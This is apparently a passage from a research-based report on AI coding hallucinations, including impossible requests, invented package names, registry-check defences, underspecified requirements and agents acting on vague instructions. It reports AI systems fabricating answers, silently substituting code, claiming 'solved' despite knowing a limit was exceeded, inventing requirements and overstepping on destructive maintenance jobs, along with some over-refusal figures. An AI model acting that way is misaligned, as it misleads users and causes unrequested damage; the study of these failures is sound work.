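One request involves two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) and two locks, A and B, which stop the threads from using the same resource at once. If one thread holds A and waits for B while the other holds B and waits for A, both wait forever. Programmers can prevent this *deadlock* by making every thread take the locks in the same order. The request calls for a consistent order, but it also calls for one thread to take A first and the other to take B first.

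The responses below are made up to show the main possibilities.

| Response | What the model tells the user | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The two requirements contradict each other, and this alternative keeps only the consistent order | Both threads take A, then B |
| Hedge | These requirements may conflict, but here is the code as requested | One thread takes A first and the other takes B first |
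| Silent substitution | Here is the code you asked for | Both threads take A, then B |
| Confident fabrication | Both threads follow the global order, so they can't deadlock | One thread takes A first and the other takes B first |

The refusal and the silent substitution contain the same working code, but only the user who received the refusal knows that it differs from the request. If the second thread had to take B first for a reason elsewhere in the program, the other user will learn of the change only when it causes a problem. The fabricated version may run properly for months, then fail when the two threads happen to reach their locks at the same moment.

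Dasu and colleagues count the last three responses as hallucinations. The hedge is the most debatable, because it gives the user a warning. They count it because the model still wrote code that can't do what the user asked, and a coding tool that copies the program into a project may omit the warning. Their fourth class of hallucination, after fabrication, hedging and substitution, is *degenerate output*, such as a bare skeleton, repeated text or no answer.

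### How often open models refused

Dasu and colleagues gave all 270 requests to 17 open-weight models. The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. They gave sound answers to the other 15%, for example by using the correctly spelled package. Leaving out the third family, where a good answer is usually possible, would raise the hallucination rate to a little over 60%.

About two-thirds of the hallucinations were confident fabrications, 19% were hedges and 13% were substitutions. If hedges are considered acceptable, the overall rate falls from 54% to about 44%.

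Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, an old, small model. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable controls, which suggests that they could refuse far more impossible requests without users losing much.

The fabrications can be elaborate. Asked to use the nonexistent JavaScript package `dotenv-vault-lite`, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models fell for the same request. For another request, gpt-oss 120B made up a quotation from Intel's processor manual to support a false claim about memory. (On ordinary, solvable coding tasks, such as those in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the user doesn't plant a false name and the model has to come up with one itself.)

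### What larger models learn to refuse

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities than nonexistent packages. The table shows average hallucination rates by number of parameters.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | JavaScript and Rust packages only | Typos, transplants and open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
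| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. The two gpt-oss models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The 120-billion-parameter version hallucinated slightly less often than the 20-billion one on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%), but not on nonexistent entities (80% against 79%).

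A likely reason is that textbooks discuss famous impossibility results, so a model can learn them from its training data, whereas hardly anyone writes that `express-fastrouter` does not exist. To reject that name, a model has to detect that it was absent from the training data, where many real packages barely appear either. Requests with a visible flaw were much easier to reject. Models accepted 14% of misspelled package names, compared with 94% of nonexistent JavaScript packages with ordinary-looking names.

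Dasu and colleagues say that larger models learn what is impossible "but not what does not exist". That overstates the contrast a little, since the rate for nonexistent entities still fell by 27 percentage points between the smallest and largest groups. With only 17 models, the correlation with size narrowly missed statistical significance, which isn't evidence of no effect. The effect of size is also hard to isolate, because the larger models are mostly newer and the researchers ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in compressed form.

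MiniMax-M3 was the exception, with a rate of 31% on nonexistent entities. It is a reasoning model, but reasoning alone didn't ensure a low rate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which also reasons, hallucinated on 68% of all requests, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which doesn't, did so on 37%.

MiniMax-M3's caution also had a drawback. On 28 of the 361 requests and controls, it used up its 16,384-token allowance before giving an answer. With eight times the allowance, it answered 23 of the 28. The benchmark counts such unanswered impossible requests as hallucinations. An empty reply doesn't help the user, but it contains no invented content, so MiniMax-M3's 23% hallucination rate is, if anything, too high.

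### How wording and judging affect the rates

Dasu and colleagues wrapped each request in one of ten everyday phrasings. Models hallucinated 64% of the time when the request began "For our internal docs", compared with 43% when the user said they were learning the language and 44% for "Quick question". Rates for requests that mentioned a deadline (52%) or a tech lead (56%) fell in between, so pressure doesn't seem to be the main factor. The researchers suggest that models go along with requests that sound like routine, already approved work.

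Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so these rates compare different sets of about 20 to 30 requests. The phrasings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the documentation phrasing and the two question phrasings is wide, from 8 to 34 points. Testing each request in all ten phrasings would separate the effect of phrasing from differences between the requests.

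Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses, with access to the note explaining why each request was impossible. It agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses. It caught 93% of the hallucinations, and 89% of the responses it flagged were hallucinations. One researcher assigned the labels before seeing the judge's verdicts, then reconsidered every disagreement. This could only raise agreement, so 94% is probably somewhat too high. Agreement on the type of hallucination was only 67%, so the split between fabrications, hedges and substitutions is approximate.

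### Newer results on closed models

Dasu and colleagues did not test closed frontier models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini line. Newer studies have given these models other kinds of impossible request, but none of the studies below includes a nonexistent package, which the open models handled worst. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar split in a group of models that includes GPT-5, which handled explicit conflicts between requirements far better than missing information as a group.

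The most detailed results come from engineering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In the impossible versions of these problems, the stated load would make the beam collapse or the stated speed would burst the disk. One problem asks what internal force remains in the beam after the load is removed, which has no answer if the beam has collapsed. The models had to return their figures with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The table shows results for six of the 12 models.

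| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Possible designs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 |

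The best models made no mistakes, even in a further test with loads and speeds only 0.01% over the limit. Gemini 4 Argon scored low on beams mostly because 15 calls returned no answer. GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible designs, but it also rejected nearly half of the possible ones.

Claude Opus 5 accepted beams loaded 30% beyond their collapse load, even though it calculated that load to within a tiny fraction of a percent when Yang and Wang asked for it separately, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failure. They examined 74 impossible designs that Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted. In 27 of the replies, the model wrote that the load or speed was over the limit, or gave a limit below it, and still reported "solved". Another 29 gave answers that fit a changed problem, such as a beam with a stronger section at its middle support, and the other 18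 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit. These three kinds of reply closely resemble the hedge, the silent substitution and the confident fabrication in the lock example.

Some of the substitutions were understandable, since the original text didn't specify which of two sections governed the strength at the support. In a direct comparison, specifying which section governed and that the figures were exact raised Claude Opus 5's rejections of the beam only from 0 to 5 of 20. Of the 15 replies that still accepted the beam, 13 included a note that the load was too high.

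Claude Opus 5 did far better when asked only whether the load or speed could be reached. It accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give a full answer, but with the simpler question it rejected all 40 and didn't reject any of the possible designs. Software could therefore ask whether a design is feasible before requesting the figures, although Yang and Wang caution that developers should test whether this helps with their own requests.

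The wording of the status rule also mattered, but less reliably. The original rule told models to answer "cannot solve" if they could not give a valid answer, which is ambiguous when three of the four requested figures are valid. Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams under this rule, 10 when the rule applied if any figure lacked a valid value, and 14 when each figure had its own status. Separate statuses did not consistently keep this advantage on new designs.

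Yang and Wang varied how many valid figures they requested alongside the impossible one. Under a single status, Claude Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams when there were no valid figures to lose and 18 of 20 when there were three. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were protecting its three valid answers.

### False theorems and missing tools

The leading models show a similar spread in mathematics. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe BrokenArXiv, a test in which models must try to prove claims that recent research has refuted. A model scores 0 for claiming to have proved the claim, 1 for correcting it without saying so, 2 for admitting that it changed the claim or could not prove it, and 3 for pointing out that the claim is false. A model that always admitted it could not prove the claim would get 66.7%.

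On the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 77.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%. Gemini's average implies that at least 40% of its responses scored 0 or 1. GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in its 168 responses to the August edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91.

This is a big change from a few months earlier. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark published in May, reports that none of the models it tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, exceeded 50% on its ill-posed mathematics problems. *Soohak* and BrokenArXiv use different problems and scoring, so their scores aren't directly comparable. BrokenArXiv also asks only for an *attempt* at a proof, so a model can report failure without disobeying, which Niimi's prompt did not allow.

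Software agents face impossible requests when they lack a necessary tool, such as a payment system for a purchase. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 such tasks by removing the tools that several models had all used to complete a task. They told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error rate of the nine models, wrongly carrying on in 23.5% of cases, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 73.9%. A small share of these may not be errors, since human checkers found that about 6% of a sample of the tasks could still be completed.

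Reasoning consistently made the models better at stopping. If reasoning generally led models to fake compliance, it should have made them worse, so the result suggests that the stop signal matters. An agent in this experiment that works out it has no payment tool can say so, whereas a model that ran out of journal articles in the bibliography experiment still had ten records to fill.

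## Software packages that do not exist

A model may supply a false package name itself, even when a programming request has a working answer and contains no planted false name like those Dasu and colleagues used. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for a tool that draws a diagram of a database. It recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` and linked to a page for it, but no such package exists.

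A *package* is a bundle of code that programmers publish for others to reuse. Most programming languages have a public *registry* that hosts packages, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust, where packages are called crates. A developer runs an install command, such as `pip install numpy`, or lists the package in a project file called a *manifest*, and software downloads it from the registry. An *import* statement makes the package's code available inside a program. The name in the import can differ from the name in the registry. For example, Python programs that use Google's Protocol Buffers import `google.protobuf`, but the package is `protobuf`.

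A *package hallucination* is generated code or advice that names a nonexistent package. It is one of the easiest kinds of invented content to measure, because a program can look up each name in the registry without a judge model.

Invented package names are a security risk because someone could publish malicious code under one, and a developer who trusts the model might install it. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack.

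### Rates in 2024 and 2026

In the first large study of nonexistent packages, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

In April 2026 Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. About half the prompts came from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and language models wrote the rest. The prompts were split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, producing 199,840 replies. The table shows the results from November 2026, which correct Churilov's earlier figures.

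| Model | Invented, of all package mentions | Python mentions only | JavaScript mentions only | Replies with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
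| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The best of the five models invents packages at almost the same rate as GPT-4 Turbo, so the best rate has barely improved. The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test. Much smaller open models still have far higher rates.

The true rates may be somewhat higher than these. Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Rates were also higher on prompts written by language models (4.8% to 5.4% of mentions) than on those from Stack Overflow (2.3% to 3.1%), which suggests that familiar questions are easier. But the models answered without tools, and a coding agent that can search a registry may invent fewer packages.

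### Counting mentions, replies or distinct names

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mention and the lowest rate per reply. The main reason is that it declined 31.5% of the prompts or returned no usable code, which lowers only the rate per reply.

Refusals explain only part of the reversal. Excluding refusals, 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's replies contain an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the five models, below Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.4%). GPT-5.4-mini also names fewer packages when it answers, about 0.7 per reply compared with Gemini's 0.9, so each reply has fewer chances to include an invented one.

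The rate per mention is the better guide to how much a developer can trust a package name a model suggests, while the rate per reply shows how often a developer will encounter an invented package. But a company that chose GPT-5.4-mini for its low rate per reply would also get no code for nearly a third of its requests. Churilov ran this model with minimal reasoning to save money, so its refusal rate might differ at other settings.

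A third option is to count each distinct name once. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues did this in *WildCode Revisited* for ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, mostly with versions of GPT-3.5. They found that 285 of the 1,984 Python modules (14.4%) and 21 of the 606 JavaScript packages (3.5%) were invented. These rates aren't comparable with the ones above, because a package such as NumPy counts once even if it appears in thousands of programs, and so does an invented name that appears in only one. Of the 285 invented Python modules, 210 appeared in a single program.

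Churilov also found that all five models invented a larger share of Python packages than JavaScript packages, the opposite of what Spracklen and colleagues found in 2024. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which are less consistent. But Python's rate was already much higher in the GPT-3.5 conversations, so the reversal may have more to do with the prompts or the method of counting than with changes in the models.

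### The names that all five models invented

Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented package names, including 104 that all five models produced (88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript). These 104 make up less than 5% of the distinct names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Getting the same name from two models is therefore weak evidence that the package exists.

More than half of the shared names (54) differ from the name of a real package by one character. Others apply a real naming convention where it doesn't hold. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has a module called `@ember/service` that looks like a separate npm package but is part of Ember's main package. Models trained on the same tutorials and documentation could easily make the same mistake.

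A model that invents a package may still know something about the subject. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a case in which Llama-3.1-8B had to suggest Python packages for working with tools from ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. It listed the real packages `cffi` and `iris` alongside two that don't exist. The paper attributes this to the model's inability to reliably distinguish real names from plausible invented ones.

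### How live registry checks lowered the estimates

In earlier versions, Churilov reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower. Churilov had compared names with package lists from 2025, which were out of date by the time the models answered, and had treated some correct import statements as false package names.

For the new version, Churilov checked the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, using two methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if all the checks agreed. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the date of the reply, so a name registered later still counted as invented.

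These corrections cut Claude Haiku 4.5's invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, like `google.protobuf`. Another 51 were packages that already existed but weren't on the old lists, and 44 were names no registry would accept, such as names with spaces. The remaining 12 were mostly cases the checks couldn't settle.

Churilov matched import names to packages with a table of about 1,157 common Python imports, so some correct but rarer imports were probably still counted as invented. This would inflate the rates for Python but not for JavaScript.

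Python's standard library can cause a similar error, because it comes with the language and isn't on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that treating standard modules such as `os` and `math` as invented raised hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for this error and found no cases. Researchers can check a registry to see whether a name exists, but they still have to decide which words in a reply are package names.

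### Why the rate for Rust looks so high

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 programming tasks to six models and extracted 48,494 mentions of crates (Rust packages). They classed 22.23% of the mentions as invented, with rates ranging from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus.

Zheng and colleagues classified 45.47% of the invented crates as real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, that the code used as if they were separate crates. Leaving these out lowers the rate to about 12%. The most common was `thread`, which appeared 1,086 times. But `thread::spawn` is correct Rust if the program has imported the standard `thread` module, and Zheng and colleagues don't describe checking for that import.

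Their ten most common invented names also include `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. Each is a standard Rust type with an extra "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character. The extraction program seems a more likely source than several models making the same odd mistake.

A measurement error could also explain why model size made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.41% with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.07% with 32 billion. When Djire and colleagues asked two general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models to recommend Rust crates, the rate fell from 63.1% with 1.5 billion parameters to 33.7% with 3 billion. The tasks were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but 22% probably overestimates how often leading models invent crates.

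An invented crate name in Rust code doesn't download anything by itself, because Rust only fetches crates that the manifest lists. The program usually fails to build.

### Retrieval and self-review

One way to reduce invented package names is retrieval, in which software searches the registry for packages relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt. Another is self-review, in which the model checks and revises its own answer. A third is to set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. Djire and colleagues tested these and four other methods on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recommended packages for 4,000 tasks, and the table shows the average share of names that were invented.

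| Language | No defence | Temperature zero | Self-review | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| All four | 29.7% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 18.1% |

Retrieval worked best overall but made JavaScript results much worse, raising the hallucination rate for seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues suspect the npm search index or its settings, but they didn't establish the cause. Self-review did no better on average than setting the temperature to zero, which needs no extra steps, but it cut Llama 3.1 8B's Python rate from 24.5% to 10.8%.

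The prompt may have contributed to the high rates. It required models to reply with only a list of packages and "no additional text", which left no way to mark a name as uncertain. Models could return an empty list, but the prompt didn't mention that option.

Prompt-based methods also had little effect in the Rust study. Zheng and colleagues tried retrieval and self-review on three open models, and the largest improvement was 3.3 percentage points. Retrieval slightly increased the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder. But if many of the supposed inventions were correct code or extraction errors, no prompt could have removed those.

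### Allowing only real names

A registry is a finite list, so software can prevent a model from writing any name that isn't on it. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained decoding, the technique that can force a model to fill in a form. It holds a list of 706,618 PyPI packages and monitors the model's output, but steps in only when the model writes `pip install` in a code block.

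From there, the software permits a token only if adding it to the name so far produces the beginning of at least one real name. After `pip install num`, the model can add `py` to make `numpy`, but it can't add letters that match no listed package. It can end the name only when the whole name is on the list.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the software, the models invented 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages they recommended, but with it they invented none. The software added at most 0.6 seconds to the average reply time, and all but one of the models recommended roughly as many packages with it as without it.

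Retraining a model on examples without false package names is less reliable than using PackMonitor and can make the model worse at programming. With a different set of prompts, retraining cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of false names from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left the score unchanged, as we would expect, because it affects only install commands.

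The software's design guarantees the zero as long as the list is correct, but only for the commands that the software monitors. The version that Liu, Liu and colleagues tested doesn't cover manifests or other project files, where a model could still name a package that doesn't exist.

### Real packages that are wrong for the task

Blocking nonexistent package names doesn't ensure the model chooses the right one. Suppose a model needs Protocol Buffers and starts the package name with `google-`. Many real packages start that way, so PackMonitor allows it. The correct package is `protobuf`, but the model can't go back and write that. It has to finish with the name of some other Google package, such as `google-auth`, which handles logins. That name passes the registry check, but the program still doesn't work.

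Liu, Liu and colleagues note that a real package may be incompatible with the rest of a program. Restricting a model to a closed list of real names can therefore replace an invented package with a real but wrong one, which may be harder to notice because the installation succeeds. They didn't measure how often this happens.

Djire and colleagues tried to measure whether recommended packages were useful. They had based each task on the description of a real package, so they built a reference set from that package and others with similar descriptions. If P is the share of a model's recommendations that are in the set, and R is the share of the set that the model recommends, then:

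usefulness = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that returns an empty list invents no packages but scores zero for usefulness. On average, only about 15% of recommendations were in the reference set, even when it contained ten packages. The usefulness score is rough because a suitable package counts as useless if its description is worded differently. Setting the temperature to zero gave the best balance between avoiding invention and being useful among the methods that Djire and colleagues scored for both.

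A package that exists can still be dangerous. Of the 2,282 invented names Churilov found, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. An up-to-date package list would include such a name until the registry removed it, so checking only that a package exists would not catch it.

Coding agents can also choose outdated versions of real packages. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested two current agents on 60 tasks, running each task three times. In runs where the agent added the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%. These versions were real, so a check of names alone would not have flagged them, but old versions can contain security flaws that newer ones have fixed.

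Their software, YUL, checks both names and versions when an agent tries to change a manifest. If a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and prompts the agent to use a real one. The agent can then reconsider its whole choice of package, whereas PackMonitor restricts a model partway through a name. If the version is outdated, YUL supplies the latest one. With YUL, Opus ended up with the latest version in 39 of its 42 outdated cases, and DeepSeek did in 52 of 54.

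Both agents sometimes chose an older version because another part of the project needed it, but more often because they relied on memory. Both used outdated versions in all 30 of their runs with GitHub Actions, a service for automating software tasks, which has no install command that looks up the latest release. Neither used an outdated version in its Python or npm runs, where install commands usually did the lookup.

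## Requirements the specification leaves out and requirements agents ignore

A program can use only real, up-to-date packages and still not do what the user wanted. The user may have left out a detail that the agent then had to decide, or the agent may have broken a rule that the user stated. Either problem can make the same test fail, but only the first calls for a better specification.

### A sign-up page with two missing details

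Suppose a developer asks a coding agent: "Add a sign-up page that takes an email address and a password and creates an account. Don't add any new packages." The developer hasn't specified which passwords are acceptable or how error messages should be formatted. The agent has to decide both, since even accepting every password is a choice.

| What the agent does | What it tells the developer | Type |
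|---|---|---|
| Requires at least 12 characters | No password rule was given, so it chose this one | Reasonable default, disclosed |
| Requires at least 12 characters | Nothing | Reasonable default, undisclosed |
| Requires a new password every 90 days | This follows the company's security policy (the agent has seen no such policy) | Invented requirement |
| Returns errors as plain text, though every other page uses JSON | Nothing | Poor default, or an ignored requirement |
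| Installs a package that checks email addresses | The page is finished | Stated requirement ignored |

An *invented requirement* is a choice the user didn't specify but the agent presents or enforces as the user's requirement. The 12-character minimum is a default because the agent doesn't attribute it to the user. It would become an invented requirement if the agent wrote "as specified" next to it or added a test that fails any sign-up page with a different minimum, even though the page would work the same way.

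The error format is harder to classify. Nobody wrote the rule down, but every other page follows it, and most developers would expect a new colleague to follow it too. A plain-text error breaks the specification only if the existing code counts as part of it.

Even short programs often depend on choices the prompt doesn't state. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) counts such a choice as an implicit assumption if a different choice would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently. In 180 deliberately ambiguous programming tasks, the code contained 676 implicit assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. About 81% of the tasks involved an assumption about error handling.

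Some defaults are unreasonable. Wu's main example is a prompt for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical program stores passwords using MD5, an outdated method too weak for the purpose. The login works and would pass an ordinary test, so the developer might not notice the problem until someone reviews the code or steals the passwords. Only 3% of the tasks involved a security assumption, but one bad security choice can matter more than all the other choices in a program.

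### What fuller specifications change

The obvious remedy for missing requirements is to write more of them down. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this with 72 people who had taken courses on software requirements. Each person used ChatGPT-4o, an old model, to write a short Python program that either suggests free meeting times or checks whether limited resources can cover a set of requests.

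A third of the participants started coding straight away. Another third first filled in a basic template with headings such as inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest filled in a detailed template that also asked for edge cases, forbidden behaviour, tie-breaking rules and properties that must always hold. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program and compared the results with the participants' own predictions.

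| Specification written first | Average tests failed, out of 33 | Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 58% | +23 points |
| Basic template | 19.7 | 50% | +6 points |
| Detailed template | 11.4 | 24% | −22 points |

The basic template made little difference, while the detailed one cut failures by 47%, but only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The participants who wrote detailed specifications also became too pessimistic about their code, perhaps because the template reminded them how much could go wrong.

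The raw differences are too large to be chance. But in an analysis that adjusted for the task, the benefit of the detailed template was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The participants also wrote the specifications themselves, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving the model a fuller prompt from that of having the participant think carefully.

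The hidden tests cover "plausible domain rules" as well as stated ones, so some failures may come from reasonable defaults that differ from the researchers' own. For example, the meeting task refers to "typical working hours" without defining them. If the tests used 9 to 5, a program that allowed meetings until 6 would fail, although it would be acceptable in many offices.

In the paper, programs whose specifications had acceptance criteria (concrete examples of correct behaviour) did worse, which could mislead people who write specifications. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that harder specifications contain more of these criteria. A simpler explanation is that the result may just reflect the difference between the two groups, since the basic template asks for acceptance criteria and the detailed template printed in the paper doesn't.

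### When every attempt makes the same assumption

Some tools try to detect when a request is missing details. They have a model write several programs for the same request, run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the request is probably ambiguous, and the tool can ask the user which behaviour is right.

This works only if the model varies its interpretation. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, July 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B on 378 short Python tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per task. All ten behaved identically and failed the tests on 23% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With the original wording, the figure was about 10% to 16%.

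One task, ambiguous even in its original form, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, including decimals, but the tests required the largest whole number. Most human programmers would probably have made the same choice as Sonnet. A "wrong" reading in this study is one that differs from what the task's author intended, so it can still be a sensible default. However, a user who sees ten matching answers could mistake the agreement for confirmation that the reading is correct.

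Ten samples also can't rule out a reading that the model rarely chooses. If the model chooses some other reading with probability q each time, the chance that k samples all miss it is:

(1 − q)^k

If a reading has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, ten samples will all miss it 35% of the time. At a 1% chance, they will miss it 90% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that running 300 samples for each of the 378 tasks with Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with about $13 for ten.

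They also simulated a conversation in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and another model that knew the intended behaviour answered as the user. This raised the pass rate on the ambiguous tasks from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% achieved with the original wording. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1-mini returned a wrong program without asking a question.

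Some of the tool's questions were about the wrong thing. If two programs share a basic misreading and differ only in how they handle an empty list, the tool will ask about empty lists. After the conversations, all the programs agreed on a wrong behaviour in 49% of ambiguous tasks, up from 23% before.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In its benchmark of 1,304 tasks, models given the same ambiguous request more than once often wrote programs that behaved differently. But Richter and Papadakis also found more disagreement on flawed requests on average. The two results are compatible if disagreement is good evidence of a gap in the request, but programs often agree even when there is one.

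Asking the model whether a request is ambiguous isn't a reliable alternative. Yang and colleagues found that models caught a high share of the ambiguous requests but also flagged too many clear ones, and generally couldn't identify which words caused the ambiguity.

### Guessing what to delete

A wrong guess by a coding agent with access to live systems can do much more harm than one in a short Python program, which usually just takes some time to debug. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old code branches and silencing alerts. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it expressed the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake would do.

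The agents worked in an isolated copy of each system and were allowed to act without confirmation. A program compared the system before and after each run and recorded an overstep if the agent changed the wrong thing, changed more than necessary or used a needlessly destructive command.

| Agent software and model | Correct action, no overstep | Overstep | Asked a question | Refused or stopped without asking |
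|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 12.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, probably because some runs ended with an empty message. The overstep rate in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate is 27% to 46%.

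Unclear targets caused the most trouble. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase that could refer to several things, such as "the old one", the share fell to 9%. The agents still acted in about 60% of runs with an unclear target, compared with 71% with an exact one. They also acted almost as often when the potential damage was high (64.0%) as when it was low (65.5%).

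Whether an agent asks questions depends on the model and the software around it. Haiku 4.5 asked often in both programs, and DeepSeek V4 rarely asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, and they recommend software with a built-in way to ask. But Codex-5.1-mini's overstep rate was the same in both programs, and its rate of correct actions was ten points lower in Codex. Extra questions help only when the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong.

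These were not the strongest models of 2026, and newer ones may be more careful. The benchmark also credits only one correct action per job, so it may occasionally penalise a defensible alternative.

### When to ask and when to choose

Agents should not ask about everything. With 3.8 unstated choices per task, a developer who requested a short function could face four questions, most of them on points that are easy to change later. Some users also presumably stop reading prompts when the answer is nearly always yes. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts.

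A rough rule is to ask when:

chance that the default is wrong × cost of a wrong default > cost of the question

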